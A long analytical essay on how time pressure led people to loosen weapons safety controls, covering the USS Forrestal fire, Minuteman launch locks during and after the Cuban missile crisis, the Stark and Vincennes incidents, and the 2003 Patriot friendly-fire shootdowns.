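Whenever a pin came out early, the ship was in the bottom row, though the weapons boards believed they were moving it from the first row to the second. That move would have raised the risk a thousandfold, but the risk would still have been small, and the boards had to weigh it against a real delay on every launch. A loader who pulled a pin could also reassure himself that the master arming switch was off and the landing gear doors were open, though neither would stop a surge. If the faulty switch let through one surge in ten, the risk in the second row was 1 in 10 from the start.

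The calculation also assumes that the protections fail independently, and in war they often don't. The boards allowed early connection because of the same hurry that led crews to pull pins early, so neither protection was a dependable backup for the other.

Jutland follows the same pattern. Men who left a magazine door open could assume that armour would keep shells out of the turret, while men who stacked charges in the working chamber could rely on the door below, if they thought about it at all. Both habits seemed tolerable because the men believed cordite would burn but not explode. Each group's estimate of p, the chance that the danger is real, held only while a barrier that other people were responsible for stayed in place.

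### Bombs from an earlier war

The rocket flew about 100 feet across the deck, tore open the fuel tank of an A-4 Skyhawk attack aircraft and hit the sea. The fuze's safety mechanism kept the warhead from exploding, but jet fuel poured onto the deck and caught fire, and at least one 1,000-pound bomb fell into the fire.

That bomb was on board because of another relaxation, which the captain did approve. The Navy was dropping modern 1,000-pound bombs on North Vietnam faster than factories could make them. Cox (2017), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in his history *H-008-6* that the substitutes, which came aboard the day before the fire, were more than ten years old and in very poor condition. The ship's ordnance officer called them an imminent danger and wanted them thrown overboard, but that would have meant cancelling the day's mission, and the supply ship had no others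 to offer. Beling reluctantly accepted the risk and had the bombs stored on deck rather than in the main magazine, where an accident could have destroyed the ship.

Modern bombs had thick cases and a more stable explosive, and could sit in a fuel fire for up to ten minutes without a full explosion, so the firefighting team had trained on that basis. Chief Gerald Farrier reached the bomb with an extinguisher less than a minute after the fire started and tried to cool it. It exploded 94 seconds into the fire. The blast killed Farrier and 26 other firefighters, according to Stewart's (2004) military history thesis, *The Impact of the USS Forrestal’s 1967 Fire on United States Navy*.

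A second bomb exploded nine seconds later, and seven more major explosions followed within five minutes. Cox reports that at least nine bombs went off, eight of them the old type. Most of the newer ones burned or lay in the fire without detonating. Beling told the investigators that his crew needed about three minutes to control the fire. His estimate may be optimistic, since seven of the ten foam stations that investigators later tested took 30 to 45 seconds to produce foam, and one produced none. But the firefighters would have had a much better chance if the bombs had behaved as their training had led them to expect.

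Burning fuel ran through holes in the deck into compartments below. By Stewart's figures, 50 of the dead were night crew asleep beneath the flight deck, and another 41 died elsewhere inside the ship. Most of those killed therefore had no part in the decisions. The fire also injured 161 people and destroyed 21 aircraft. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* puts the total damage at more than $130 million, including $72 million to repair the ship. A procedure meant to save minutes per launch had left the Navy without the carrier for more than eight months, until sea trials resumed in April 1968.

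### Blame and reform

The board of investigation cleared Beling and found that poor and outdated technical documents "at all levels of command" had contributed to the accident. Admiral Ephraim Holmes, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, disagreed and added a letter of reprimand, which the head of the Navy ordered him to remove. Beling became an admiral but never commanded a ship again.

The Naval Safety Command's modern summary lists "combat time pressures resulting in waivers and on-the-fly procedural changes" among the causes, and draws the lesson that individual sailors can defeat a robust system of controls by not following procedure. That is too hard on the sailors. Those who plugged in the rockets early were doing what the ship's weapons boards had agreed, and the control meant to back them up was defective. Collins (2017), in *Fire Aboard Ship*, an article for the Navy's magazine, is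 more accurate in describing a series of mistakes that people could probably have prevented one at a time but that together made disaster almost inevitable.

The Navy changed its arming procedures, improved the interlocks and added protection against power surges. It began a programme to develop munitions that are less likely to explode in a fire. It also brought back firefighting training for every sailor, which it had dropped after the Second World War in favour of specialist teams, and fitted carriers with systems to wash down the flight deck with foam or water. A new Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board began reviewing munitions before they went to the fleet. The board addresses part of what went wrong on Forrestal, because it can examine a weapon's protections together and without the pressure of a launch schedule.

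In January 1969, hot exhaust from an aircraft starter set off a Zuni on the carrier Enterprise. Bombs exploded there too, and 28 people died. Cox credits the lessons from Forrestal and the absence of old bombs for the quicker control of the fire and the lower death toll. Stewart found that the Navy readily bought new equipment and improved training, but that its investigators' proposals mostly failed when they clashed with its culture or its way of assigning people. For example, the investigators had wanted ships to keep their trained crews together before a deployment, because 37 per cent of the damage-control personnel who attended Forrestal's refresher training had transferred off the ship before it sailed for Vietnam.

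## Nuclear launch controls during the Cuban missile crisis and after

An accidental rocket launch put the carrier Forrestal out of action for more than eight months. An accidental nuclear launch could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, but a missile that fails when ordered to fire does not deter anyone. A nuclear weapon must therefore always work when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise, a requirement specialists call the always/never problem.

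Protecting a nuclear weapon against misuse makes it less reliable, because each protection is one more part that can fail or that an enemy can destroy. Measures that help a weapon survive and fire also make it less safe. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* explains that the superpowers kept bombers in the air in the early Cold War so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground, but that moving bombs around ready for use made accidents more likely.

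### Two crews in two places

The Minuteman, an American intercontinental missile, entered service in underground silos in Montana in 1962. A two-person crew in a buried launch control centre looked after ten missiles, and five such centres made up a squadron. A launch required commands from two centres, so a single crew that went mad or misread a message could not start a war.

These figures are invented. Suppose each crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a launch command without an order, and an attack has a 1 in 5 chance of destroying each centre before its crew can act. Suppose also that all these events are independent.

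| Centres needed for a launch | Chance of a launch without orders | Chance that an ordered launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| One, with one built | 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| Two, with two built | 1 in 100 million | 36% |
| Two, with five built | About 1 in 10 million | About 0.7% |

Requiring a second launch control centre makes misuse far less likely but nearly doubles the chance that an ordered launch will fail. Spare centres remove almost all of that increase if any two centres can carry out the launch. If the rule requires two centres and only one exists, every ordered launch fails. In October 1962, Malmstrom Air Force Base was in this situation.

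### The first Minutemen at Malmstrom

President John F. Kennedy announced on 22 October that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Two days later the contractor handed over the first ten Minuteman missiles, known as Alpha Flight. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell 2021) reports that Malmstrom's missile wing accepted them before the contractors had finished testing. General Thomas Power led Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command in charge of bombers and long-range missiles. He told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them.

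Andrus's airmen wired the critical part of a second launch control unit into the circuits of the only finished centre. Two crews of two could then turn four keys together in one room, supplying the two commands the system required. Hallsell, the wing's historian, dates the first missile's alert to 3:07 p.m. on 27 October and says that all ten were ready five days later. An earlier Air Force account, *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis* (Wright, 2003), appears to put the first alert on 24 October. The *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) supports the later date, but describes the missiles' condition as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert".

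Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, brought the episode to public attention. Connor reports in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* that Sagan found officers had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so they could launch immediately without authorisation from Washington. Hallsell's account confirms the rewiring but also shows that the officers were not acting on their own, since SAC's commander had told them to find a way. The rewiring made them physically able to fire without an order, but nobody gave them permission to do so.

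The double crew kept the number of keys the same but lost the independence that made the second centre valuable. Four people in one room read the same messages and share fears, and one armed person might coerce the other three. A normal crew of two would have had to turn all four keys at once, which the layout may have made impossible.

SAC also asked engineers to assess the risk of an accidental launch at the silos. The system passed, but SAC still had crews close the heavy steel silo lids, lock them by hand and set each missile's safety switch to safe. A missile that fired by accident would then have exploded under its lid. If a real order came, a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the charges that blew the lid open, then drive away quickly in a pickup truck to escape the launch.

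The launch crews could not launch immediately while the lids stayed locked, because they also needed help at the silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) notes that the safety switch on today's Minutemen is in the silo's equipment room, out of the launch crew's reach. Andrus was still uneasy. He said later that being 99 per cent sure there could be no inadvertent launch was not good enough when the alternative was a third world war.

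Sagan also made the more serious allegation that someone altered the evidence before a post-crisis investigation to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done. Hallsell does not mention this. If it is true, senior officials, like Forrestal's captain, were answerable for a risk that their subordinates had kept from them.

The military gain was small. SAC had 186 missiles on alert by 3 November, so Alpha Flight made up about 5 per cent of them, and *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) puts the American advantage in nuclear weapons at 17 to 1. In the earlier sum, M, the military loss from leaving the missiles off alert, was modest, while H was a nuclear war. Power could have replied that nobody knew how the crisis would end and that visible readiness might deter an attack. That is a reason to hurry the missiles into service, but it justifies the rewiring only if the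 locked lids made an unauthorised launch extremely unlikely.

### Kennedy and the Jupiters in Turkey

In the same week, Washington also tightened its control over the 15 Jupiter missiles it had stationed near Izmir in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. Seydi (2010), in *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the arrangements for their ownership and custody confusing. The missiles were at the disposal of NATO's commander in Europe, while American personnel kept custody of the warheads. Congressional staff feared that the leaders of an army coup in Turkey might seize American weapons there, according to a declassified memorandum described by History News Network.

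Kennedy thought the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiter missiles in reprisal if he attacked Cuba. He feared that their crews would mistake a limited strike for the start of a general war and fire. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* reports that on 20 October he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, order the crews not to fire without his direct authorisation, even if they were attacked.

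Two days later Nitze reported that the Chiefs considered such instructions already in force and objected to a new order because it would compromise their standing ones. He added that, under the standing orders, a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required immediate execution of the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war". Nitze insisted that nothing could be launched without a presidential order, but Kennedy would not take the Chiefs' word for it and told him to have the instructions issued again.

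Within an hour General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent an urgent message to NATO's commander ordering that nobody fire the Jupiter missiles in Turkey or Italy without the President's specific authorisation. If anyone tried, the American custodians were to destroy the weapons or make them inoperable.

Disabling the Jupiters would have deprived the alliance of a few vulnerable missiles, but one mistaken launch could have started the war Kennedy was trying to avoid. The stakes at Malmstrom were similar. Kennedy asked what would happen if somebody fired a missile by mistake, while Power had asked how to get ten more ready.

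A weakness of Kennedy's order was that it depended on custodians obeying it in the minutes after an attack, with Soviet warheads possibly on the way. No attack came, so nobody knows whether they would have obeyed. It also took Kennedy's personal attention, twice in three days, to reinforce a rule the Chiefs thought was already clear. He could not give the same attention to a rewired control centre in Montana if nobody told him about it. Katzenstein quotes Sagan's conclusion that Kennedy did not have "unchallenged final control over U.S. nuclear weapons".

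### The eight zeros

A more lasting remedy is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a code. If only higher authority holds the code, a crew cannot use the weapon on its own. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, believed he had ensured that the Minuteman missiles had such locks.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Bruce Blair (2004) wrote that Minuteman missiles had launch locks, but everyone knew the combination. Strategic Air Command (SAC) had quietly set the locks to 00000000 because it worried less about unauthorised launches than about the locks interfering with wartime orders. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said the launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialled any digit but zero. When he told Robert McNamara, the former defense secretary replied, "I am shocked,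 absolutely shocked and outraged."

After the story spread, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the Pentagon's reply that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), the reply also described a launch as two separate processes, in which crews first unlock the missile and two launch centres then command it to fire, using codes that are not kept in the centres.

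Blair (2015) answered with documents:

- A technical manual in force in June 1973 says that the code switches on the launch panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions.
- The launch checklist in that manual tells a crew member to turn the enable switch, and has no step for entering a code first.
- A manual of March 1978 adds a step for inserting an unlock code. Blair says it is the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention one.
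- SAC's official history for 1977 describes a programme to prevent unauthorised launches by "removing the launch enable code" from the control centres.

The setting for normal conditions is weak evidence on its own, because crews might have dialled in a real code before firing. The checklist rules that out, at least for 1973. SAC's history is the strongest evidence against the Air Force, because the command could not have removed the code from the centres in 1977 unless it had been there before. Blair also points out that the Air Force illustrated its reply with the newer panel and did not mention the change.

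The denial might be literally true if the Air Force regards eight zeros as a default setting and not as a code. But Blair's main point would still hold, since crews before 1977 had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. His evidence is weaker on SAC's motive, where it is largely his own testimony, and on the years before his service. A launch still took two people turning keys and normally a second centre, so the zeros did not let one officer start a war. They did remove the protection against crews acting together and against attackers who captured the control centres, a danger Blair had pressed the Air Force to consider.

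SAC finally made the lock work as part of a plan to save money by using fewer launch crews. Nuclear Companion reports that the programme, Rivet Save, let one member of each pair sleep on duty, which cut the number of crews by a third. SAC could no longer rely on the two to watch each other, so it installed panels that needed a code sent with the launch order. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules.

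### Which failure the decision-makers feared

Both generals and presidents have loosened nuclear controls at some times and tightened them at others. Kennedy tightened them and Power loosened them, but SAC itself locked the silo lids at Malmstrom and removed the zeros in 1977. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes declassified documents in which successive presidents granted conditional launch authority to senior commanders.

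The presidents acted because they feared decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. According to Blair, secret American studies all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could do both. If the unlock codes were kept only in Washington, destroying the city might also make the missiles in Montana unusable. SAC therefore had good reason to worry about locks, but a combination that every crew knew was a poor solution. Keeping codes at several protected headquarters would have reduced this danger without giving them to everyone who might misuse them.

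People's greatest fears therefore explain these choices better than their rank does. Those who feared that the weapons would not fire gave the crews more control, while those who feared a mistaken or unauthorised launch gave them less. Authority then determined whose view prevailed, but officials could use it only on problems they knew about. Kennedy knew about the problem with the Jupiters and could overrule the Chiefs, but McNamara could not correct a setting because nobody had told him about it.

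### Protections beyond the crew's reach

The workarounds at Malmstrom and on the code panels were possible because the people near the missiles had all the parts or information they needed. Later designs withhold something essential from them.

A coded lock requires a code that a launch crew cannot obtain by rewiring its control centre. According to a Department of War article on today's Minuteman III, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching the missile. An officer quoted in the article compares enabling the missile to cocking a gun. The launch crews must then cast what the Air Force calls a launch vote.

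Other protections are inside the warhead, mainly to prevent accidents. Designers enclose the firing electronics in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The only way through is a switch called a strong link, which stays open until it receives a specific pattern of signals that a fire or a lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. One type requires 24 signals, each of two possible kinds, and locks itself after a single wrong attempt. If each signal were a coin toss, a random sequence would match about once in 17 million tries. Another type closes only when the missile's motion matches a proper launch.

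Each strong link has a weak link beside it, a part such as a capacitor that fails at a lower temperature or under a lighter blow. In a burning aircraft, the weak link should fail first and disable the warhead before heat damages the strong link enough to let a signal through. This eases the always/never problem because a normal launch neither burns nor crushes the warhead, so the weak link rarely prevents an intended detonation. The signal pattern is not secret, however, so only the coded lock protects against deliberate misuse.

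These protections help prevent accidents and restrain crews, but they do not restrain the people at the top. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, only the President can authorise a Minuteman launch. A coded lock will open on a presidential order even if the order is reckless. Restraint at that level has to come from law, such as a proposed US ban on letting AI make launch decisions. Locks also cannot stop a headquarters that fears a decapitation strike from sending out the codes early in a crisis, which would give crews control of the last step again.

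## Air-defence rules and two sets of mistaken shootdowns: the Gulf in 1988 and Iraq in 2003

Air-defence crews face the always/never problem with every unidentified aircraft, and they often have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire. They may lose their ship if they hold fire on an attacker, or kill the people aboard a harmless aircraft if they shoot. An American frigate held its fire in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, and 37 of its crew died. Less than 14 months later, an American cruiser in the same waters shot down an airliner carrying 290 people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks.

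### The Stark holds its fire

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the American frigate Stark was patrolling international waters there. Its crew had little fear of Iraq, which was almost an ally and whose aircraft flew over American warships every day.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* reconstructs the attack. Shortly after 20:00 the Stark's crew learned of an Iraqi Mirage fighter about 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) away. At 21:02 the fighter's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked to send the standard warning, and Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, in charge of the combat information centre, replied, "No, wait." At 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship, but Moncrief did not notice for two minutes. By then the pilot was launching the first of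 two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The first hit at 21:09 and the second within 30 seconds. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) gives the toll as 37 dead and 21 wounded.

The Stark had a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that in automatic mode finds and fires at incoming missiles without a human command. The crew had left it on standby. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released a censored copy of his report. He found that nobody was at the weapons control officer's post when the fighter began its attack run. The technician who operated the Phalanx had left on personal business. The crew armed the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar, only seconds before the first impact.

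One operator had also switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles. He later explained that it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. This was an improvised bypass of the kind Ye describes in industrial plants. The alarm might not have saved the ship, since neither operator at that console saw a missile warning on the screen. The Phalanx might not have saved it either, because the missiles approached near the edge of the gun's field of fire.

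Sharp did not blame the rules of engagement, which already allowed the Stark to defend itself against hostile intent "without absorbing the first hit". Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had prepared to defend itself under the same rules when another Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles. The Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff.

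But commanders had given crews a different impression of what they expected. According to the Naval Institute's account, the commanders worried mainly about mines and political incidents, and mistakenly shooting down an Iraqi aircraft would have been very embarrassing. Moncrief's hesitation fits that emphasis, although the emphasis cannot excuse the empty posts. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, and its weapons officer received reprimands and left the Navy.

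### Permission to fire first

After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described them in a review attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The revision "clarified" commanders' authority to act on hostile intent, stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their ships and crews. In September 1987 Washington reissued a notice to all countries whose aircraft used the Gulf. The notice told pilots to listen on the distress frequencies and identify themselves when asked, and warned that they might be fired on if they ignored a challenge or flew in a threatening way.

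Much of this permission was old. A standing order for the force, apparently written before the Stark attack, told captains, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The biggest change came after that attack killed 37 sailors in May 1987, when commanders' warnings shifted from shooting too soon to shooting too late.

By July 1988 the rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain who judged that an aircraft was about to attack could therefore fire without knowing what it was. A separate instruction told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran, including airliners, "unknown assumed enemy".

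Crews had further reasons for suspicion. American and Iranian forces had fought a day-long battle in April 1988, during which Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter there. American intelligence also warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed in and opened fire on the boats at 10:13 Iranian time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

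Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second and compared the result with what the crew remembered. Heights are in feet and distances in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 miles away, transmitting code 6760, a code that civilian aircraft can use | Some later recalled hearing that Iranian fighters had taken off |
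| 10:19 | About 4,000 feet, 40 miles | Began radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles, still only code 6760 | Reported a military code linked to F-14s and labelled the aircraft "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 10:22 | 9,000 to 10,000 feet, 20 miles | Captain held fire and ordered a fire-control radar to lock on |
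| 10:23 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,000 feet at 14 miles | Reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up; captain decided to fire |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles | Captain turned the firing key at 10:24:05; two missiles launched 17 and 18 seconds later |

The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship, and killed all 290 people aboard. The aircraft was still climbing within its assigned airway.

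Headquarters was a weak check because the task force commander had no usable real-time data link. He had only the Vincennes's own report, which wrongly identified the aircraft as an F-14. He agreed to the plan to fire but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

### How the crew came to see a diving fighter

The false military code probably came from another aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the identification supervisor had selected the airliner at take-off, then left his interrogation equipment pointing at Bandar Abbas airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The Aegis computers never attached the code to Flight 655.

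A check of the airline timetable should have caught the mistake. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that a sailor looked for the flight but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. One officer suggested a "possible COMAIR", or commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark and kept fighting the gunboats.

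The reports of a dive are harder to explain. The Vincennes's four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current height. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to read its height on a smaller display and remember the previous reading. The petty officer who made most of the reports had a display that showed the airliner climbing. Yet he used every free moment on the internal circuit to announce that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. An experienced officer beside Rogers passed this on without looking at his own read-out.

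Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had misread the display, or had called out falling distances that others mistook for heights. Navy medical specialists thought stress had led him to fit the evidence to an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The tapes also show that someone called up, for five seconds, a track number that the airliner had briefly carried. By 10:22 that number belonged to a distant military aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the Vincennes later reported for its target. Someone may have read the wrong aircraft's data, but this is an inference from the figures that Fogarty did not make.

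Meanwhile, the ship's forward gun had jammed with a round in the barrel, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear threw books and equipment across the combat information centre. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The errors continued after the battle. In his first public account, Crowe said the airliner was diving, outside its usual corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty had contradicted each point.

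### Were the rules to blame?

Fogarty and Crowe disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data in his own combat system, he might not have fired. Crowe thought that removing the errors would probably have changed nothing, because even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have been "unidentified assumed hostile", closing and silent. He argued that Rogers was entitled to connect it with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that no such proof came.

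Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is also a strong criticism of the rules. If the ship's crew would have shot down an airliner climbing in its own airway even after reading every instrument correctly, then the rules required the people on board to prove they were harmless when they did not know they were under suspicion.

The aircraft's silence was poor evidence of hostility, because an innocent airliner would have behaved in the same way as a determined attacker. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with his climb and with two air traffic control centres. Airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects a fire-control radar, so locking on would probably not have warned him. The Vincennes's warnings gave a course, speed and height, but the versions Fogarty quotes never included the transponder code, which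 would have told the pilot that the warnings were meant for him.

A count of lives gives an idea of how sure a captain ought to be. Suppose that holding fire on an attacker costs 37 lives, as on the Stark, and that firing on an airliner costs 290. If p is the chance that the aircraft is innocent, firing saves lives on average only when

p × 290 < (1 − p) × 37

This holds when p is below about 11 per cent, so the captain should be at least 89 per cent sure that he is under attack before he fires. If he gives each passenger a tenth of the weight he gives each sailor, 44 per cent is enough. If he weighs them equally but the attack could sink a ship with 350 aboard, he needs to be about 45 per cent sure. Rogers had heard that an F-14 was diving at him, so he could reasonably have been surer than any of these figures require. He could not reasonably have been so sure if he had had the data on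 his own ship's tapes.

The frigate Sides was operating under the same rules about 18 miles away, and its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. He saw it climb past 11,000 feet, picked up no radar signals from it and knew that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gunfight. Even so, his judgement shows that the rules allowed a captain to hold fire.

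Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the man also had to talk to headquarters by radio. An officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training took over the ship's air-warfare post. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, concluded that the change had removed a double check on the reports from the consoles. In the last minute, the officer at the air-warfare post pressed buttons repeatedly while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. Rogers does deserve credit for holding fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, although he already had permission to shoot.

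The shootdown probably would not have happened without the misreading, which the rules made lethal. Rogers let the aircraft come inside 20 miles even though he believed it was an F-14, so he was evidently still looking for a reason not to fire, and the reports of a dive took that reason away. Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, but an accurate report of a steady climb would have been the best evidence available to him that the aircraft was harmless.

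The Pentagon punished nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators had faulted one officer for passing on information without verifying it. Crist had given an officer a letter of censure, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged, although Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

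### How a Patriot battery classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer compares the speed, height and path of each object with stored descriptions of threats. It also sends a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft should reply with the right code. An object that fits a threat's description and gives no reply appears on the crew's screen as that threat.

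In automatic mode the system can fire by itself unless the crew stop it. In other modes someone has to order the launch. Automatic mode exists for heavy missile attacks, in which several warheads might arrive faster than people could deal with them. Like the radar generator's battle short, it is an override designed in advance, but it bypasses human approval rather than a thermal cut-out.

That design was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. On these figures, two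 of the eleven objects that Patriots are known to have engaged were friendly aircraft.

### The protections that failed the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a nearby Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen appeared to be coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

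The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. Nearly every safeguard that should have protected the aircraft had failed or was missing. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the inquiry's facts.

| Protection | What was wrong | Did haste cause it? |
|---|---|---|
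| Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in the power supply, with no warning in the cockpit | No |
| Battery's IFF | It lacked the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used | Partly |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery | Yes |
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have | No |
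| Crew training | It taught crews to fire early and trust the system, with little on false alarms | No |
| Flight procedures | The planned routes ignored where the Patriots were and where they could shoot | Partly |

The battery most likely lacked communications because it was rushed into action before its equipment arrived. The inquiry thought this might also have made it harder to obtain the missing codes. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

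The other faults are more troubling because the coalition had time to find them. Broad criteria make sense for a system that might face any enemy, but by March 2003 the coalition knew it would be fighting Iraq. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The battery could have recognised the Tornado only through this mode.

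A delay would probably have saved the Tornado's crew. Anti-radiation missiles and descending aircraft look alike to a computer for only part of their paths, and the inquiry believed the system would have reclassified the Tornado once its course changed. But a Patriot crew facing a real missile could not safely wait for that, so instructors had taught crews to engage early.

### Tighter rules and a second shootdown

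In the next mistake, a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site. Nobody died, but Patriot crews and pilots on their own side now had reason to fear each other.

According to later accounts of the war, commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by ordering Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire automatically, and to make them ready only for a ballistic missile. The standby setting thus became an interlock between the computer's classification of a target and the launch.

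On 2 April a Patriot unit detected what looked like a ballistic missile. By these accounts an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently expecting to decide separately whether to fire. But the control software was still in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary confirms only that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile.

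If this account is right, the new rule protected aircraft only until someone lifted it, and it did nothing about false missile tracks. It also depended on the officer knowing what the machine would do next. Commanders had restored human approval through a launcher setting, but the officer who changed the setting did not realise that he was approving a launch.

Although one more death followed the tightening, the standby rule may still have been useful. Coalition aircraft flew thousands of sorties after the Tornado was lost, and the rule may have prevented other launches that nobody recorded. It also did not visibly weaken missile defence, since no ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged caused damage or loss of life.

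SpaceNews summarised the board as concluding that the Patriots had too much autonomy. The board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. Those additions are essential, because the Vincennes case shows that human approval achieves little by itself. The Vincennes crew misread correct tracking data from Aegis, and the Patriot crew believed their computer when it misidentified the Tornado. In both cases someone approved a launch without an independent way to check the information behind it. The Vincennes did keep its one working Phalanx in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, so the system could prepare at full speed while people still decided whether to shoot.

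### Does one kind of error breed the other?

The 1987 and 1988 cases support the idea that a disastrous failure to fire makes wrongful firing more likely. The attack on the Stark led directly to revised rules, and Fogarty listed it among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Other officers would have learned from the careers that ended after the attack, as well as from the new rules, not to wait too long to fire, even though the Stark's officers were also at fault for an unready ship.

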